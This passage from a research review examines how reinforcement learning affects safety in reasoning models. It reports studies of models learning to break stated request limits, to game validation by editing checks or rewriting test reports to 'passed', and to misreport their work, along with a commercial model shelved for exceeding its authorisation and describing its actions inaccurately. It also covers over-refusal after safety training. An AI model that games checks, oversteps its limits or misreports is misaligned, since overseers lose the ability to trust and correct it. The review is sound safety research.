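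Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of prompts and models. Most prompts produce the same outcome almost every time, so a classifier can predict it early. Yamaguchi and colleagues traced the decision sentence by sentence only on prompts where different traces led to different outcomes. Even on those prompts, the distilled Llama's first sentence often determined the outcome, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies.

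None of the four models in Ri and colleagues' main tests belongs to the s1.1 or OpenThinker families, whose refusals of direct requests rose most when their thinking was removed. Justifications may matter more in those two families. Yong and Bach provide some evidence that the words themselves have an effect. When they appended s1.1-7B's justifying sentences to harmful prompts, the original Qwen model and models from other families complied too. But a sentence in the prompt looks like a claim by the user, so it may influence a model more than an assumption in the model's own chain of thought.

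## What happens when the reward conflicts with a stated restriction?

In mathematics training, refusing earns no reward, but the problems also contain no rule that the model could gain reward by breaking. Tasks with tools can contain such rules. Suppose a model works as an agent, calling software over many steps to complete a job, and its instructions allow ten requests to an outside service. If an eleventh request would get more of the job done, a reward for finished work favours breaking the limit. Cho and colleagues' covariance result predicts a loss of safety in this situation, because the runs that break the rule earn more reward.

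Experiments on small and mid-sized models show that models can learn to break a restriction when doing so earns reward, even when the instructions state the restriction plainly. These experiments provide much less evidence about whether the same models would also answer harmful requests more often.

### Two conditions for a conflict

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that meet two conditions:

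1. The model can reach the basic goal of the task without breaking any stated requirement.
2. At least one run that breaks a requirement earns more reward than every run that respects them all.

Together, these conditions ensure that the model never has to break a rule to finish a task, so a violation can't be blamed on an impossible task. Shen checked the conditions by executing two example runs for each task, a compliant one that reaches the goal and a violating one that earns more reward than any compliant run could. A run by the model counts as a "profitable violation" if it breaks a requirement and earns more than the compliant maximum, or more than an upper bound on that maximum.

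The reward can conflict with a restriction in different ways. In the API task, the model completes jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the service keeps working beyond the limit. The reward measures the work done, so the model can earn more by making extra requests and completing more work. In the validation task, the model has to repair software and publish a report showing that the current version passes its checks. Here the reward depends on the report, so the model can earn it by changing the checks or publishing an old report.

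### What the task reward taught

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B using GRPO. One version received only the task reward, while another also lost 1 point for any run that broke a requirement at any stage. The table gives their results on the API task, and each figure is based on 48 attempts. Real work is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
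| Real work, generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Real work, tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Runs that broke the tight limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |

The model trained on task reward alone did more work than the original model under both limits. Under the generous limit, it did nearly all the work without needing to break any rule. Under the tight limit, three quarters of its runs went over the limit. The penalised model did barely more work than the original under the tight limit, which suggests that most of the reward-only model's gain there came from requests it was not allowed to make. A developer who measured only the amount of work would see steady progress and miss the violations.

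On the validation task, training on task reward alone raised the reported score almost to its maximum, while real repair work fell from 0.926 to 0.208 under the looser rules and was 0.072 under the stricter ones. Profitable violations rose from one of 48 runs to all 48. A better measure of repair would remove the incentive for these violations. It would not help with the API task, where the reward already measures real work, regardless of whether that work was permitted.

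Conflicts don't need to be common in the training data for a model to learn to violate restrictions, though it learns more slowly when they are rarer. Shen mixed tasks with a tight limit into otherwise similar tasks whose limits left no conflict. After the same amount of training, the share of profitable violations on the API task was 18.8% when a quarter of the training tasks had a conflict, and 81.3% when all of them did. With further training on the quarter-conflict mix, the share kept rising and reached 97.9% (47 of 48 runs) after 128 updates. This training used 256 tasks with eight attempts at each, so about 64 conflict tasks were enough.

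Each comparison apparently uses only one trained model of each kind, so we can't tell how much the results would vary if Shen repeated the training. The differences on the API and validation tasks are too large to come from chance in the test runs. Shen acknowledges that it is unknown whether larger models would change as much.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let V_c be the highest reward that any compliant run can earn and V_s the highest reward for a run that breaks a requirement. In a conflict, V_s is larger. A penalty of λ leaves V_c unchanged and lowers V_s to V_s − λ. Compliance is therefore the best policy exactly when:

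$$V_c > V_s - \lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda > V_s - V_c$$

The penalty for a violation has to be larger than the difference in reward between the best violating run and the best compliant run. In one of Shen's tasks, preparing a billing system for release, the best compliant run earns 0.87, while a run that uses an outside service without permission and relies on outdated evidence earns 0.91.

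| Penalty | Best compliant run | Violating run | Which earns more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.91 | Violating |
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.88 | Violating |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.86 | Compliant |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.09 | Compliant |

The threshold in this example is at least 0.04. It could be higher, because Shen showed only that this violation earns more reward than every compliant run, and another violation might earn more. If rewards range from 0 to 1, as the published ones appear to, a penalty of 1 is enough for any reward gap smaller than 1.

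The formula assumes that the checker catches every violation. This is realistic in Shen's environments, which record each action, but it would not be for many real jobs. If the checker catches a violation with probability p, the expected penalty is pλ, and the condition becomes λ > (V_s − V_c)/p. With a penalty of 1, the checker has to catch more than 4% of violations if the gap V_s − V_c is 0.04, and more than half if the gap is 0.5.

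The condition also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. The penalised model still broke the tight limit in 8.3% of its API runs, although doing so could no longer increase its reward. A conflict doesn't always lead to a violation, either. On the billing task, a model trained on task reward alone completed the job without breaking any rule.

### What the penalty changed

On the API task, the penalised model did not avoid the penalty by leaving permitted requests unused. When the limit was generous, it made more requests than the tight limit would have allowed in 93.8% of runs, without breaking any rule. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one, and its real work rose from 0.708 to 1.

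The result was weaker on the validation task. The penalised model had no violations in 48 runs under the stricter rules, but under the looser rules it scored 0.813 for real repair work, compared with 0.926 for the original model. If the two scores come from the same test, the penalty prevented the collapse in repair work, but training still made the model somewhat worse at repairs.

Shen also tested whether the training carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Models trained on the API task and a similar budgeting task had to release a piece of work whose rules changed along the way. For example, the owner might revise the validation rule after a report had passed, so the model needed a new report. Across 32 such tasks with two attempts at each, both trained models did all the work, but the model trained on task reward alone finished without a violation in 53.1% of attempts, compared with 89.1%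 for the penalised model. The original model managed 67.2%, so the penalised model gained 22 points over its starting point, less than the 36-point gap between the two trained models.

The penalty helped less on harder versions. When the tasks combined changing rules with permissions that the owner withdrew and later restored, the rates were 45.3% without the penalty and 56.3% with it. In a public-services setting, the penalised model finished without a violation in fewer than half of its attempts.

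The penalty worked much less well on a model that had already learned the shortcuts. Shen continued training one such model in two ways. It broke a rule in 44 of 48 API runs with task reward alone, and in 34 with the penalty. On the budgeting task, the counts were 43 and 31. The penalty did no obvious damage to the model's ability, since it lost almost none on the API task and improved on the budgeting task.

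GRPO may be part of the reason, because it scores each run only against others in the same group. If every run in a group breaks the rule, subtracting 1 from all of them has no effect. With groups of eight and a 90% chance that any run breaks the rule, 0.9⁸ or about 43% of groups would contain only violations. At the original model's rate of 27%, almost none would. This calculation assumes that runs are independent and that violations are equally likely on every task, and Shen did not test the explanation. Still, it is a reason to apply the penalty early, while the model still produces compliant runs for comparison.

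### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

A model might learn only the shortcuts that its training rewards, or its behaviour might change more widely. Anthropic reported a wider change in a November 2025 study of reward hacking, in this case making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (March 2026) summarises the study as showing that models that learned to cheat in Anthropic's own coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who wrote the paper at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters.

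In one version of their experiment, the system prompt described three ways to cheat and told the model not to use them. One was to end the program before the tests could fail, and another was to rewrite the test report to read "passed". All four models learned to cheat anyway under most training settings, although the largest did so less consistently. This is a useful check on Shen's result because a different group ran the experiment and used a different kind of task and, in most cases, much larger models.

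The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model near its starting point, did not reliably prevent the cheating. The highest coefficient in the main comparison was 0.02, twenty times the value DeepSeek used for R1. In two comparisons, the penalty made the chain of thought less honest, because the model more often wrote as if it were solving the problem and then cheated. The team treats this result as preliminary. If it holds up, developers who rely on reading chains of thought to detect cheating would miss more cheating when they train with the penalty.

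The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than the cheating. In another version of the experiment, the models learned about the tricks from synthetic documents instead of the prompt. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but a repeat of the same training gave 39%. Neither run exceeded 10% on the other three tests. The highest rate on the colleague test, 71%, came from a model of the same size that had both the documents and a prompt describing the tricks. The published average for the 65% model is 12.8%, which matches dividing the total by six, the number of tests in Anthropic's study. However, the team had dropped two of those tests as unsuitable, and the average over the remaining four is 19.3%.

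Some of this misbehaviour had other causes. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, raised average misbehaviour for two of the four models, whereas Anthropic had found no rise. The smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when the researchers disabled the tricks during reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the increase over this control was statistically significant, so cheating probably contributed there.

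Golechha and colleagues tested a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, in the hope that it will not learn to see itself as a model that breaks rules. They tried six instructions, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. The model learned to cheat under all six, and the inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests. Anthropic had reported clearer results for this method. The reproduction used one run per instruction, so it is too small to refute those results, but it does not support them either. Even where inoculation works, it only limits the spread of misbehaviour. It does not teach a model to respect the original restriction, because it removes that restriction from the prompt.

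None of the four tests includes a standard set of harmful requests, so the reproduction can't show whether learning to cheat also makes the models less likely to refuse such requests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Commercial models also overstep when pursuing a task. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic identified recklessness as a recurring problem, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model, partly because of similar behaviour.

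OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it had shelved the release. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its authorisation without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's original report. The Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations.

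Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. This points towards the kind of conflict that Shen studied. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. A reward for finishing tasks would favour persistence, and a persistent model has more opportunities to take such actions.

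But none of these accounts has been shown to be the cause, and others are possible. In its safety overview of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributed that model's better alignment to changes throughout its development, from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A change at any of those points could also have made GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment worse. Outsiders would need results from different stages of its training to find the cause.

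The results here also depend on the choice of test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

### Breaking a task rule and answering a harmful request

An agent that exceeds the request limit on a legitimate task disobeys the user who set the limit. A model that tells a user how to steal card details should have refused, but it is obeying the user. The two failures can therefore have opposite causes. If training made a model more obedient in general, it should answer more harmful requests and break fewer task rules.

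A model that pursues reward for its own sake could also exceed a request limit but still refuse harmful requests. OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that forms an idea of its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model might exceed the limit when it expects a grader to count only finished work, and refuse a harmful request when it expects a safety grader. Shen's results don't require this explanation, since the model may simply have learned that more requests produce more output.

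OpenAI's later models provide some evidence that jailbreak resistance and conduct as an agent can change separately. Jailbreak resistance fell in the GPT-6.2 models, but they were about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those involving work as an agent, according to the company's summary quoted by thezvi. However, they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

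Shen's experiments show that rewards for results can override a stated restriction, which weakens one argument for expecting refusals to survive training. Recognising a rule does not ensure that a model follows it, much as Yong and Bach found that models could call a request harmful and answer it anyway. But the violations in Shen's tasks earned a reward, while complying with a harmful request earns nothing in mathematics training. The results would bear more directly on refusals if the training tasks asked for things a model should normally decline, such as breaking into a server in a security exercise. Refusing would then forfeit the reward, so training would favour compliance, as it did violations in Shen's tasks.

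## How much does safety training restore, and at what cost?

Safety training can make a reasoning model refuse plain harmful requests again, sometimes with very few examples. It is less effective against jailbreaks, and some methods also weaken the model's reasoning or make it refuse harmless requests. Unlike an external filter such as DeepSeek's, safety training stays with the model when people download the weights. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and larger commercial models may respond differently.

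### How much of the loss comes back

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests before reasoning training, 30% after it, and 88% after a repair. The share restored is the part of the loss that the repair recovered:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{regressed}}{\text{original} - \text{regressed}} = \frac{88 - 30}{95 - 30} \approx 89\%$$

A share above 100% means the model ended up safer than it was before reasoning training. The calculation needs all three values, and most repair studies lack the original one, so they can show an improvement but not the share restored. They usually start from Qwen3 models, without a checkpoint from before reasoning training, or from DeepSeek's distilled models, most of which never had refusals to restore.

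An exception is s1.1-7B, which started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both models and then fine-tuned s1.1-7B on several safety datasets. These included STAR-1, from which Yong and Bach took their safety examples, and R1-ACT, whose traces contain reasoning about what the user wants, whether the request is harmful and how to respond. The shares below are calculated from the published scores.

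| Test | Original | Regressed | With STAR-1 | Restored | With R1-ACT | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors, safe | 97.0% | 28.0% | 100.0% | 104% | 97.0% | 100% |
| StrongREJECT, safe | 94.6% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 109% | 98.1% | 106% |
| WildJailbreak, safe | 56.8% | 48.8% | 95.6% | 585% | 100.0% | 640% |
| BeaverTails, harmful | 18.6% | 55.1% | 17.1% | 104% | 40.0% | 41% |

STAR-1 restored all the safety that reasoning training had removed. The recovered shares of the lost safety are very large on WildJailbreak because s1.1-7B had lost only eight points there. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already weak against jailbreaks, so a model that only returned to its level would still have been weak.

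R1-ACT appears to reverse the safety regression completely on three tests but by less than half on BeaverTails. BeaverTails was scored by a different classifier, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a developer who ran only the other three tests would have missed that 40% of the answers to BeaverTails' harmful prompts were still harmful.

Yong and Bach repaired the same model with 50 safety examples, which restored at least 94% of the lost safety on direct requests, assuming the original attack success rate was at most 5%, as they report.

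### Teaching a model to apply written rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series models. It works in four steps:

1. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy. The model writes a chain of thought that applies the policy, then an answer.
2. A grader model that also has the policy scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
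3. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples with the policy removed from the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules well enough to recall them.
4. In reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that comply with it.

OpenAI also trained versions with safety data in only one of the two stages, either the training on examples or the reinforcement learning. Their results fell between those of a model with no safety data and those of the fully trained model, so the safety data in both stages seems to contribute.

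In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to DeepSeek's distilled models. They found that when R1 was given written policies, it sometimes reasoned its way around them by assigning a harmful request to a less restricted category. They therefore chose requests that clearly deserved a refusal and told R1 to refuse whenever it noticed an obvious risk. They discarded responses that did not refuse, which left traces for 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreaks, and fine-tuned five models on these for one pass.

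On StrongREJECT, where 0 is the safest score and 1 the worst, the five models scored between 0.25 and 0.62 before safety training and 0.00 after it. But the training had a serious side effect, as the models also refused more of XSTest's safe prompts. The table counts full refusals, and the gap is the difference between the two refusal rates.

| Model size | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Gap |
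|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 17.5 → 13.5 points |
| 7 billion | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 27.1 → 9.2 points |
| 8 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 17.7 → 51.4 points |
| 14 billion | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 19.7 → 63.4 points |
| 32 billion | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 21.7 → 62.2 points |

The three larger models became much better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, while the two smaller models became worse and mostly learned to refuse anything that looked suspicious. *RealSafe-R1* describes a "slight increase" in refusals of safe prompts, which understates a rise from 8.4% to 88.8%. The likely cause is that all 15,000 training examples end in a refusal.

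SafeChain, another dataset from 2025, also consists of traces written by R1, but it covers harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. SafeChain sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a classifier judged all five safe. This rule discards many of the prompts a model most needs to practise on. If R1 answers a prompt safely half the time, the chance of five safe answers is about 3%, compared with 59% if it answers safely 90% of the time.

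### Training on the model's own refusals

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own responses instead of an outside teacher's. Lee and colleagues assume that a model that complies with harmful requests can often still recognize them as harmful, as Yong and Bach also found. To each harmful prompt, they add an instruction saying that the request is harmful and the model should refuse. The model then generates reasoning and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Lee and colleagues remove unsafe responses using Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and fine-tune the same model on the rest, with the instruction removed from the prompts.

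The ThinkSafe paper compares its method with existing ones on Qwen3 and DeepSeek's distilled models. One existing method, DirectRefusal, pairs ordinary refusals with a short fixed thought. The next table gives harmful-answer rates for the first three benchmarks, refusals of harmless prompts for XSTest, and average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests.

| Model and training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refused | Reasoning |
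|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| + DirectRefusal | 24.4% | 1.9% | 28.1% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| + SafeChain | 41.2% | 39.0% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| + STAR-1 | 24.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| + ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 1.2% | 78.4% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, before | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| + DirectRefusal | 32.4% | 0.6% | 32.6% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
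| + SafeChain | 44.5% | 46.3% | 42.5% | 1.6% | 64.1% |
| + STAR-1 | 21.3% | 3.5% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| + ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 26.5% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

ThinkSafe clearly did best on Qwen3-8B. On the distilled Llama, STAR-1 removed more harmful answers than ThinkSafe but caused more over-refusal and a larger loss of reasoning. This fits with Lee and colleagues acknowledging that ThinkSafe needs a model that already has some safety knowledge. The distilled Llama probably had less of that knowledge because DeepSeek made it from a base model.

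SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much worse on StrongREJECT. R1's traces may have passed on some of R1's tendency to comply with harmful requests, which would do more damage to a model that was fairly safe to begin with.

The same family of classifier filtered ThinkSafe's training data and scored the results, so the model could have learned to score well with that kind of classifier in particular. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a useful check on Qwen3-8B in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, where the average of ThinkSafe's harmful-answer and over-refusal rates was 4.5% when judged by Llama Guard, 5.3% by GPT-6 and 4.9% by human raters. However, most of the baseline figures in their main results table are identical to Lee and colleagues', so the table is not an independent replication.

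Lee and colleagues also explain why a model's own refusals should disturb it less than a teacher's. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, α the probability that its answer passes the safety filter, and p⁺ the same distribution restricted to answers that pass. For any other distribution r over passing answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

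The first term is the same for every r. If a model passes the filter 10% of the time, it is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. The second term is zero only when r equals p⁺. The model's own safe answers are therefore the safe target closest to the original model, and using answers from a teacher that writes differently adds to the distance.

ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach this optimum, because the added instruction also changes how the model writes. But the method hardly works without the instruction. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own ordinary answers, filtered by SafeChain's five-out-of-five rule, the average of its harmful-answer and over-refusal rates rose slightly, from 19.6% to 21.3%.

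ThinkSafe reports perplexity as evidence that its data stay close to the model. Perplexity is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. Perplexity also falls when a text is repetitive, so some of this difference could come from similar-sounding refusals in ThinkSafe's data.

Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on refusals written by DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two models are about the same size, so a difference in size doesn't explain the loss.

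### When every answer gets the same reward

Reinforcement learning can also reward safe answers directly. But GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, and on a harmful request all the answers may be equally unsafe. If p is the probability of a safe answer and G the size of the group, the probability that a group contains both safe and unsafe answers is:

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^{G} - (1-p)^{G}$$

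When p is 0.5, 99% of groups of eight are mixed, but only 34% are mixed when p is 0.05 and 8% when it is 0.01. The model therefore has the fewest chances to learn from the requests on which it most needs to improve.

In a preliminary run, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups contained only unsafe answers. If each answer had had an even chance of being safe, only one group in 256 would have been entirely unsafe. The model's failures were evidently concentrated on particular requests, which it answered unsafely almost every time.

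Some training runs also include an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. When all the answers in a group score the same, only this bonus and the KL penalty still influence the update. Chen and colleagues analyse a case in which every answer within the model's reach is unsafe. Setting the derivative of the two remaining terms to zero gives:

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_{H}}$$

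λ_KL is the weight of the penalty, and λ_H is the weight of the bonus. If they are equal, a is 0.5, and a model that gave one kind of unsafe answer 90% of the time and another kind 10% of the time would move to 75% and 25%. Its answers would become more varied but no safer, as Chen and colleagues observed on difficult requests.

Their method, Beacon, changes GRPO in four ways:

- It pairs the highest-scoring answers in a group with the lowest-scoring ones and drops the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences.
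- For harmful prompts, it also trains the model to reproduce a safe reference answer, taken from ThinkSafe's data. The model then has something to learn from even when all its own answers are unsafe.
- For harmless prompts, it rewards usefulness and honesty as well as safety, so a needless refusal scores poorly.
- It adds an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, which keeps ordinary behaviour stable without holding back changes to refusals.

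| Model and training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 38.2% | 8.3% | 43.0% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| + GRPO | 32.6% | 32.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 75.7% |
| + Beacon | 3.2% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 78.0% |
| Distilled Llama 8B, before | 52.3% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| + GRPO | 18.8% | 7.7% | 12.4% | 25.6% | 63.3% |
| + Beacon | 20.9% | 0.6% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 67.9% |

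Plain GRPO barely helped Qwen3-4B and made it worse on StrongREJECT. It made the distilled Llama much safer, but also made it refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts. Beacon avoided both the poor safety results and the over-refusal.

The breakdown of what each part contributes is less reliable. One row gives an average safety error of 2.36% and a refusal rate of 14.4% on XSTest. XSTest makes up a quarter of that average in the main results, so this refusal rate alone would add 3.6 points. The row must use a different average or contain an error. The over-refusal figures are still plausible. The refusal rate on XSTest was 14.4% without the two changes for harmless prompts and 1.2% with them.

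Reinforcement learning also takes much more computing time. Lee and colleagues ran GRPO with a safety reward on Qwen3-0.6B for 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three hours, including data generation. ThinkSafe had a lower average of the harmful-answer and over-refusal rates (29.7% against 37.0%), but GRPO had slightly higher reasoning accuracy (45.7% against 44.0%).

### Practising recovery from unsafe reasoning

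A model that usually refuses gives GRPO the opposite problem, because groups in which every answer is safe are just as uninformative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, get around this by starting some attempts from the model's own mistakes:

1. While the model reasons during training, a guard model checks the text token by token.
2. If the reasoning turns unsafe, the system cuts it off at the first unsafe token and stores the prompt with the partial reasoning.
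3. In later attempts, the model has to continue from that point. It earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and 0 otherwise.
4. For harmless prompts, the answer must also not be a refusal.

The system discards the oldest stored fragments as new ones are added, so the model trains on mistakes it still makes. The underlying algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that skips groups with identical rewards. Training used 3,000 prompts, half of them harmless.

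The Qwen3-8B results below are shares of safe answers, so higher is better. Fortress contains adversarial prompts about risks to national security and public safety.

| Training | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest answered | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 95.2% | 63.3% | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| SafeChain | 84.6% | 66.6% | 66.8% | 56.0% | 100.0% | 39.0% |
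| STAR-1 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| DAPO alone | 99.5% | 89.0% | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-ReSET | 100.0% | 98.1% | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

DAPO alone raised safe answers on HarmBench by 26 points without reducing accuracy on AIME, and the model still answered nearly all of the harmless prompts. In Chen and colleagues' test of the same model, plain GRPO improved the HarmBench score by only seven points. DAPO skips uninformative groups, which may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also used different rewards and data. Plain reinforcement learning is probably more effective than it looks from the GRPO baseline in *Rethinking GRPO*.

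### The safety tax

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "safety tax" in 2025, after finding that safety training restored a reasoning model's safety but lowered its reasoning accuracy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it formally. If J(θ₀) is reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) performance afterwards, the tax is:

$$T = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

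Xie and colleagues found that safety training caused a very large drop in the reasoning accuracy of s1.1-7B, which had averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests beforehand. They suspected that the drop occurred because the safety data was written in a style unlike the model's own, so they had the model rewrite each reasoning trace and answer in its own words before training. When a rewrite was too long or turned into commentary on the task, they kept the original text.

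| Safety data | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered about 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal and 58% with R1-ACT, but only 20% with STAR-1. Unfamiliar wording therefore seems to cause much of the loss with the first two datasets and little of it with STAR-1. Rewriting may also have made DirectRefusal's fixed thoughts more varied, which could account for some of its recovery.

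The accuracy figures need caution. In this study Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 19.2% of MATH500, while Cho and colleagues measured 77.2% for the same model. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. This suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in a format that could be scored, or reached the limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together. Some of the measured drop in accuracy is probably due to changes in format or length, which are still a problem, rather than to a loss of reasoning ability.

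How the developer trains the model seems to matter at least as much as the data. Three teams fine-tuned models on STAR-1 and then tested them on MATH500:

| Study | Model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 81.4% | 54.3% |
| *Self-ReSET* | Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 94.2% | 93.7% |

The loss from safety training ranges from half a point to 27 points. Xie and colleagues updated all of the model's weights over five passes through the training data. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Using LoRA is a likely reason for their much smaller losses, though no study here tested its effect separately from other differences in training.

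RealSafe-R1 also lost little capability. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one Xie and colleagues used, and average scores on five general tests changed by between −0.1 and +2.4 points across the five model sizes. That average includes TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness and rose at every size. Without it, the average fell by about one to two points for four of the five models, and coding scores fell at all five sizes. The claim in the report's title that safety came "without compromising reasoning capability" is therefore only nearly true.

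Sun and colleagues try to remove the tax during training itself. At each step they calculate one direction of change that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

In a model with only two weights, the safety update g_s might be (2, −1) and the reasoning update g_r might be (0, 1). The safety update would then move the second weight in the opposite direction from the one reasoning needs. The inner product of the two updates is −1, so the method corrects the safety update to (2, 0), which leaves the second weight unchanged. When conflicts are severe, this correction removes much of the safety signal, so the method also favours reasoning problems that conflict least with safety.

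The guarantee holds only for small steps and for reasoning problems like those in the training mix. But Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. That would extend the evidence to far larger models than most studies in this area cover.

### Over-refusal after repair

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, and maths tests don't detect this because maths problems give the model no reason to refuse. After safety training, RealSafe-R1's 7-billion-parameter model scored one point higher on MATH500 but refused nearly nine in ten harmless XSTest prompts. DirectRefusal had similar effects on the four Qwen3 models that Lee and colleagues tested, with refusal rates between 32.0% and 83.6%.

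The methods that kept over-refusal low all gave the model harmless prompts to answer during training. ThinkSafe's over-refusal rates on the same Qwen3 models were 1.2% to 6.4%. Self-ReSET also gives no reward for refusing a harmless prompt. Including harmless prompts takes little extra effort, so there is little reason to leave them out.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains a model on harmful prompts with two separate rewards, one for harmful reasoning and one for a safe final answer. The idea is that a model that has thought through the harmful reading of a request can better tell when that reading is wrong. The reasoning reward stops rising once a classifier's harmfulness score reaches 0.3, so the model gains nothing from more extreme content. Each reward applies only to its own part of the output. When the researchers gave the whole output one combined reward,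 the reasoning became far more harmful than intended, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful.

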